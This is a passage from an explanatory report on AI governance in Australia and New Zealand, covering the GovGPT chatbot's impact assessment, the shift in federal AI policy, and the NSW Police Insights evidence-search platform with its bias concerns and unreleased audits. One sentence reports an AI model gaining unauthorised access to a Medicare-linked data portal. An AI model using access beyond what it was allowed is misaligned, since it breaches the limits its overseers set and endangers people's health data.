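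That is difficult when people do not know that AI was involved. CEDA cites Australian Human Rights Commission research which found that 46 per cent of Australians did not know the government used AI to make important decisions about them. Hume was right that existing laws cover AI, but people will struggle to use those laws if they do not know that AI influenced a decision. This is a strong argument for binding duties to disclose the use of AI and hear challenges when the system is high-risk, but a much weaker one for low-risk tools, where the cost of compliance could exceed the harm.

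### GovGPT in New Zealand

In a New Zealand pilot, a public body used Microsoft's impact assessment itself. The pilot, GovGPT, was a chatbot that answered questions about government services using information from public websites. Microsoft built it in 2024 with Callaghan Innovation, a government agency that supported business innovation, and Whāriki, a Māori business network. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used an OpenAI model. The team planned to demonstrate it in September, open it to the public from October and retire it in December.

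Whitman, Atkinson and Garland wrote *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* by filling in the template that Microsoft had published in 2022. The New Zealand authorities later released it under the country's freedom of information law. Its blank fields suggest it may be a draft.

Several of the team's answers are useful. The team warned that the chatbot could give incorrect or conflicting information, and that users might trick it into producing harmful or false statements. It planned to show sources with each chatbot response and to make users accept a notice about the system's limits before they began. It also recognised that the chatbot could repeat biases in government websites.

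Other answers are hard to reconcile with the form's own guidance:

- **Sensitive uses.** The team answered "No" to all three triggers. The first covers any use or misuse that could affect access to social welfare benefits or services. One of GovGPT's suggested questions asked what benefits a business owner was entitled to, and a wrong answer could discourage someone from applying.
- **Task complexity.** The team chose "moderately complex". The template gives writing prose from a user's prompt as an example of a complex task, and that is how GovGPT answered questions.
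- **Setting.** The team chose "simple environment", for which the template's example is a controlled research setting. GovGPT was meant for anyone in New Zealand.
- **Decisions.** In one part of the form, the team wrote that people might act on the answers in decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses. In another, it marked the goal on decision making as not applicable, because users should not treat the answers as advice.

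The last answer relies on a disclaimer, but people use a government chatbot to find out what to do, and many will act on what it tells them. This is more of a concern because the team also selected the least demanding level of human oversight, in which staff would respond to system alerts but not otherwise supervise the chatbot.

The authorities withheld the document's table of possible benefits and harms for each group, to protect "free and frank" opinions. The later summary lists only one harm, biased information, although the form's instructions are to include every harm the team has identified. A list of supported languages still contains the placeholder "[INSERT]", and the sign-off section is blank.

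The template also has no question about how someone could challenge an answer or obtain a remedy, and a government that adopts it accepts the vendor's view of what needs checking. An Australian federal pilot instead based its assessment on the eight national principles and asked officials to explain how they would ensure contestability, according to DTA's *Context, data and rationale*.

The GovGPT document does not name Hickin, who by then held the Asia policy post, and there is no evidence that he worked on it. His known connection to New Zealand is his earlier job as chief technology officer for Australia and New Zealand. There is no known statement by him on New Zealand's AI policy.

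### What became of the frameworks

The Australian Government did not turn the 2024 guardrails into law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort", and by October the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, favoured voluntary frameworks, according to *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025), an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations.

On 21 October 2025 the industry department published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduced the ten voluntary guardrails and eight principles to six recommended practices. By then Hickin was running the department's National AI Centre. The department's page on the 2019 principles now describes them mostly in the past tense, but they are still the basis of the Data and Digital Ministers' *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024), which covers governments' own use of AI.

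The National AI Plan of December 2025 confirmed the retreat from tougher rules. Existing laws would remain the foundation for managing AI risks, according to The Star's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued in UTS's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025) that the failure to modernise the law was already causing harm through AI-enabled scams, deepfakes and abuse.

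On 23 April 2026 Microsoft and the government signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on carrying out the plan. In July the government announced Australian Standards for AI, including legal duties on power and water for large data centres. Microsoft welcomed the direction in *A blueprint for Australia's success in the AI era* (2026). The government's AI safety priorities that month included a legislated digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design for safety and act early on possible harms.

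Binding rules on AI models returned to the agenda after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for companies that develop the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

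This is closer to the international rules Hickin presented in 2024 than to the abandoned guardrails. It regulates the developers of powerful models, whereas the guardrails would also have applied to organisations that used AI in high-risk settings. As announced, the new safeguards would not give a rejected loan applicant a way to challenge the bank's software.

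## What happened when the principles were applied to a police system?

In 2021 Hickin praised Insights, a New South Wales Police Force platform that used Microsoft's AI to search evidence. That November a state committee he sat on raised a concern that the platform could bias investigations. Insights is the best-documented system he endorsed that could affect a person's liberty.

### What Insights did

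NSW Police gather about a terabyte of video a day from sources such as street cameras, body-worn cameras and police cars. The Insights system let officers search footage for vehicles, locations and objects, including a backpack, a tie or the type of shoes a suspect wore. It could also combine CCTV and dashcam footage and plot a person's movements on a map.

The platform also transcribed recorded interviews. An officer might need two or three hours to type up a 20-minute statement, while Insights took seconds or minutes, according to Microsoft's *NSW Police steals a march on criminal activity*. Microsoft called the accuracy "good-to-great" but gave no error rate, which matters in a police interview because one missing "not" can turn a denial into an admission.

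Police ran the platform on their own computers and sent some material to Microsoft's Azure cloud for processing. After some months of trials, they fully switched on the AI services in February 2021.

Microsoft's main example was a murder and assault investigation with 14,000 pieces of CCTV footage. Insights loaded and prepared the footage in five hours, and detectives pieced together the sequence of events within days. Microsoft said the analysis would previously have taken them months. If that estimate is right, Insights helped cut the work from months to days.

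Police also used Insights to investigate the 2019–20 bushfires. They combined some 17 sources, including lightning and wind records, with location data from the phones of suspected arsonists, and such data could either implicate or clear a suspect.

### Hickin's praise and Microsoft's assurances

Microsoft's announcement, probably from around June 2021, ended with a statement from Hickin. He called it a privilege to work with NSW Police, said the system was "accelerating justice", described it as AI used "for the good of the entire community", and did not mention any risks.

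According to another part of the announcement, police had designed the system with "ethics front and centre". Its lead architect, Raj Bhaskaran, said they had consulted stakeholders. He also said that extensive testing and training had ensured the system avoided biases, according to iTnews' *NSW Police runs AI over evidence using Microsoft Azure*. Neither Microsoft nor the police named the stakeholders or gave test results.

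Microsoft also pointed out that Insights did not use facial recognition. It said this was in line with its June 2020 promise not to sell the technology to police in the United States, though that promise did not cover Australian police.

Microsoft's last assurance was that its Office of Responsible AI had reviewed many AI systems against the company's principles and considered their possible effects on human rights. Microsoft did not say that Insights was one of those systems or that it had passed, though a reader could easily get that impression.

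The announcement described some plans as if they were finished. Microsoft presented Insights alongside IPOS, a new operating system for police records that it said "replaces" a 1994 database. The Audit Office of NSW's *Upgrades to core policing technology* reports that the police ended the main supplier's contract in 2022 after spending almost $20 million for no lasting benefit, and that they do not expect to complete the program until 2031. The failure of IPOS is not evidence against Insights, but it is a reason to seek evidence about Insights beyond the announcement.

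### Was Insights a sensitive use?

Microsoft published its sensitive-use test in 2022, after Insights went live, although its staff were already reviewing sensitive uses in 2021. Insights would probably have met all three of the test's triggers.

The trigger that most clearly applies is the effect on a person's legal position. A CCTV match could lead police to question, arrest or charge someone, and a transcript error could change the apparent meaning of an interview. The trigger for injury also applies, because a mistaken arrest can cause serious distress or turn violent. The system also affects human rights, because following someone's movements across many cameras affects their privacy, and searches that fall more heavily on some communities affect equal treatment.

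Microsoft's test also covers possible misuse, so the police's control over the system does not remove the need for a review. Microsoft could reply that it supplied a general service for recognising objects, which the police trained and used as they chose. But it had adapted the service for the police and knew their purpose well enough to advertise it.

A review by the Office of Responsible AI could reasonably have approved Insights with conditions, such as requiring officers to check every match and listen to the original recording before relying on a transcript. Microsoft had turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on patrol, but Insights searched recorded material for objects, and detectives decided what to do with the results.

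### The review committee's concern

The NSW Government set up its AI Review Committee in 2021. According to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*, the government appointed 11 people, including Hickin and the human rights commissioner, Edward Santow, with the state's chief data scientist, Ian Oppermann, as chair. They were to advise agencies on managing the risks of AI systems and help develop the state's AI assurance framework, a procedure for rating those risks.

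The committee cannot stop a project, although Information Age has called it a watchdog. Agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

The committee discussed Insights in November 2021. Its concern became public in February 2025, when The Saturday Paper's *NSW Police Force’s use of AI raised watchdog concerns* reported that using the tool could bias criminal investigations and crime prevention. The evidence came from documents sought under freedom of information law, because the committee does not publish its reports. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Brave New and Inaccurate World of Artificial Intelligence Policing*, the committee feared that police might wrongly treat people as suspects for appearing in high-crime areas. Information Age described the risk as bias against communities more likely to feature in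 the surveillance feeds.

This can happen without facial recognition, even if the software never makes a mistake. Suppose police are looking for a thief with a grey backpack, and one person in every thousand carries one. They search footage from two suburbs with the same crime rate. Cameras recorded 50,000 people in the first suburb and 5,000 in the second, which has fewer cameras. A perfect search finds about 50 people with grey backpacks in the first suburb and five in the second. At most one of them is the thief. If police question everyone the search finds, they will question about ten times as many innocent people in the first suburb.

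The effect can then reinforce itself. If police record those conversations, the first suburb will seem to have more suspects. That may bring more patrols and cameras, and therefore more footage to search.

Bhaskaran's assurance about bias does not resolve the problem here, which is where the cameras are and which footage police choose to search. Image recognition tests can show only whether software identifies objects equally well in different conditions.

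Insights might also have made policing fairer. Without it, detectives would have the same uneven footage and much less time to watch it, so they might rely more on hunches about who was guilty. A quick search could also find evidence that clears someone. To judge the system's effect on fairness, researchers would need to know whom police questioned because of its searches and how many of those people had done nothing wrong. Neither Microsoft nor the police gave such figures when they promoted the system.

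The committee had reason to worry about existing patterns of policing. NSW Police kept a separate watchlist, the Suspect Target Management Plan, of people they thought likely to offend. By 2022, 71 per cent of the young people on it identified as Indigenous, according to Justice and Equity Centre figures quoted by The Saturday Paper. Police began using AI to suggest names for the list in November 2020 and dropped the program in 2023. The list shows that Indigenous communities were likely to be harmed if Insights was biased, but it is not evidence of such bias.

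Hickin's praise came before the November meeting, so he was not ignoring a warning from his own committee. But under Microsoft's rules, staff were already supposed to look for harm to different groups, and the risk from uneven camera coverage was foreseeable without any new discovery.

### Hickin's two roles

The government knew about Hickin's job when it appointed him, and a technologist from a large supplier can help a committee understand what a product does. But even if he is fair-minded, he has an interest in the result when the committee examines a system that uses his employer's technology and that he has publicly endorsed.

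A committee member with a conflict of interest usually declares it and leaves the discussion. Reports of the November 2021 meeting do not mention whether Hickin attended, declared an interest or stepped aside. The committee recorded a concern, so his membership did not prevent criticism. Without the minutes, nobody outside the committee can tell whether he influenced the wording of that concern or the committee's advice to the police.

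Information Age wrote that Hickin "deployed" Microsoft technology to agencies while he was on the committee. He appears in the announcement only as a spokesman, so his practical role in the project is uncertain. The magazine also called him a "safe pick" for the National AI Centre because he had experience in both promoting and auditing AI. IPAA ACT's phrase "independent contributor" is hard to apply to a discussion of Insights.

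### The conflict over biometrics

Sources disagree about what kind of AI the Insights platform contained. Information Age reported that legal academics were concerned about its "biometric" models, which carried a higher risk of misidentifying minorities. Biometric systems identify people by physical or behavioural traits, such as the face, voice or way of walking. Microsoft said Insights identified objects and did not use facial recognition, and Sydney Criminal Lawyers, who are critical of the police, agreed.

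One possible explanation is confusion with another system. NSW Police also used Cognitec's facial recognition software, which misidentified West African people almost seven times as often as white people. Senior police told the state parliament in 2024 that they were comfortable with facial recognition because a match was never the only evidence for a charge. Digital Rights Watch's *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI* (January 2026) reported that public outcry had since forced police to scrap the Cognitec software.

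Insights may also have changed. In Microsoft's longer article, the police technology chief, Gordon Dunsford, suggested that AI might one day find an individual by their "unique gait". That would be biometric even though it doesn't use the face, but there is no evidence that police added this capability.

The detailed accounts from 2021 make it likely that Insights launched without facial recognition, but they do not rule out every other biometric method, or later additions. The lack of facial recognition also matters less than it may seem, because an officer can still follow one person through a city by searching for a particular tie, bag and pair of shoes.

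### The unreleased audits

In March 2025 Information Age reported that Hickin had refused to release the Office of Responsible AI's audits of Insights or a summary of them. If the report is right, the office did assess the platform, which Microsoft's announcement had left unclear. The office's findings and any conditions it set are still unknown.

The claim rests on that one report, which does not give Hickin's reasons or a reply from Microsoft or the police. Jeremy Nadel, who wrote the Saturday Paper article, also covers police AI for Information Age, so the two outlets should not count as independent sources. Hickin may have lacked the authority to release the audits, since they concerned a customer's system.

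Microsoft's rules do not require it to publish internal reviews, so its refusal did not break them. But the refusal is hard to reconcile with Hickin's later argument that assurance would make people more willing to trust AI. Microsoft had used its review process to reassure the public about a police system, then gave the public no way to check the findings.

There are good reasons to withhold parts of such an audit:

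- Details of how police search footage could help offenders avoid detection.
- The documents may contain information that belongs to the police or concerns active cases.
- Reviewers may write less frankly if they expect publication, which would make the audit less useful.

The police minister, Yasmin Catley, has taken a similar position on other software. She told parliament that police do not disclose how they gather intelligence, according to Information Age's *Police AI use raises bias, secrecy fears*.

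The argument for publication is that police have power over people who never agreed to use the product. Unlike a bank's customers, who can sometimes go elsewhere, these people cannot choose a different police force. A suspect may never learn that an object search led police to them, and so may have no chance to challenge it. Jonathan Hall Spence of the Justice and Equity Centre told Information Age that police using AI tools should be clear about their safeguards, because personal liberty is at stake.

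None of the reasons for secrecy justifies withholding a summary. Microsoft could have disclosed the date of the review, the version it covered, any conditions, and whether reviewers considered uneven camera coverage. None of this information would help someone commit a burglary. New Zealand's authorities released most of the GovGPT assessment and withheld the parts they considered sensitive.

A New South Wales program that uses AI to detect drivers without seatbelts has gone further. Transport for NSW has published explanations and videos of every stage of the process. At least three people review each possible offence before a fine is issued, and drivers can contest the fine in court, according to the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). The program shows that a government can explain how AI helps it enforce the law, although seatbelt checks need less secrecy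 than a murder investigation.

Even a complete Microsoft audit might not have resolved the committee's concern, because Microsoft could test how well its software recognised a backpack, but the police controlled which footage it searched and what officers did with a match. The police would have needed to do an assessment as well.

### What New South Wales has changed

The state's AI assurance framework did not exist when Insights went live. It became mandatory in March 2022 and also applies to systems already in use. Under the original rules, an agency had to send its assessment to the committee if the risk was still mid-range or higher after safeguards, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024).

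In August 2022, the police also created an AI ethics board by widening the duties of an existing board on biometrics and object recognition. Catley described it in *Responses to Supplementary Questions on Notice* (2025). It meets every two months and has ten members from the force and two from outside. The force requires all its AI projects to apply the state framework, but its own ethics principles have no compliance requirements. Catley said police knew of no breaches of the framework. In her answers about the board and the framework, she did not say whether police had gone back to assess Insights.

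State auditors have found that practice lags behind the rules. In 2025 they counted 357 AI tools across 21 large agencies. Fewer than half of those agencies had a formal AI policy, and 15 kept a central inventory, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*.

The following year the Audit Office of NSW looked more closely at ten agencies that used AI heavily or could benefit most from it. Only half had an AI policy. All ten kept registers, but four recorded only the systems they had assessed under the framework, so unassessed systems could be missing from their registers. Of 15 projects the auditors checked, two had no framework assessment because they began before the framework existed, as Insights did. The auditors told agencies to assess every system that requires it by 30 June 2027. The findings cover the agencies as a group, so they do not show how well the police performed.

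The government tightened the procedure in 2026. Agencies used to rate their own risks, but a revised framework now assigns a rating automatically from their answers to questions, according to iTnews' *NSW Police to set up AI centre*. The new police centre will lead risk assessments and oversee vendors. Since July, a new policy has required agencies to register every AI use and refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the committee, as Gliddon reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (2026). The policy also adopts the federal ethics principles, including the right to challenge a decision.

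Santow, now an academic, chairs the committee, and Hickin is no longer a member. The current list includes nobody from a large technology supplier. It includes Assistant Commissioner Rodney Smith, who chairs the police ethics board, according to Digital NSW. If the police refer a system to the committee, Smith could be advising on a proposal his own board has already considered.
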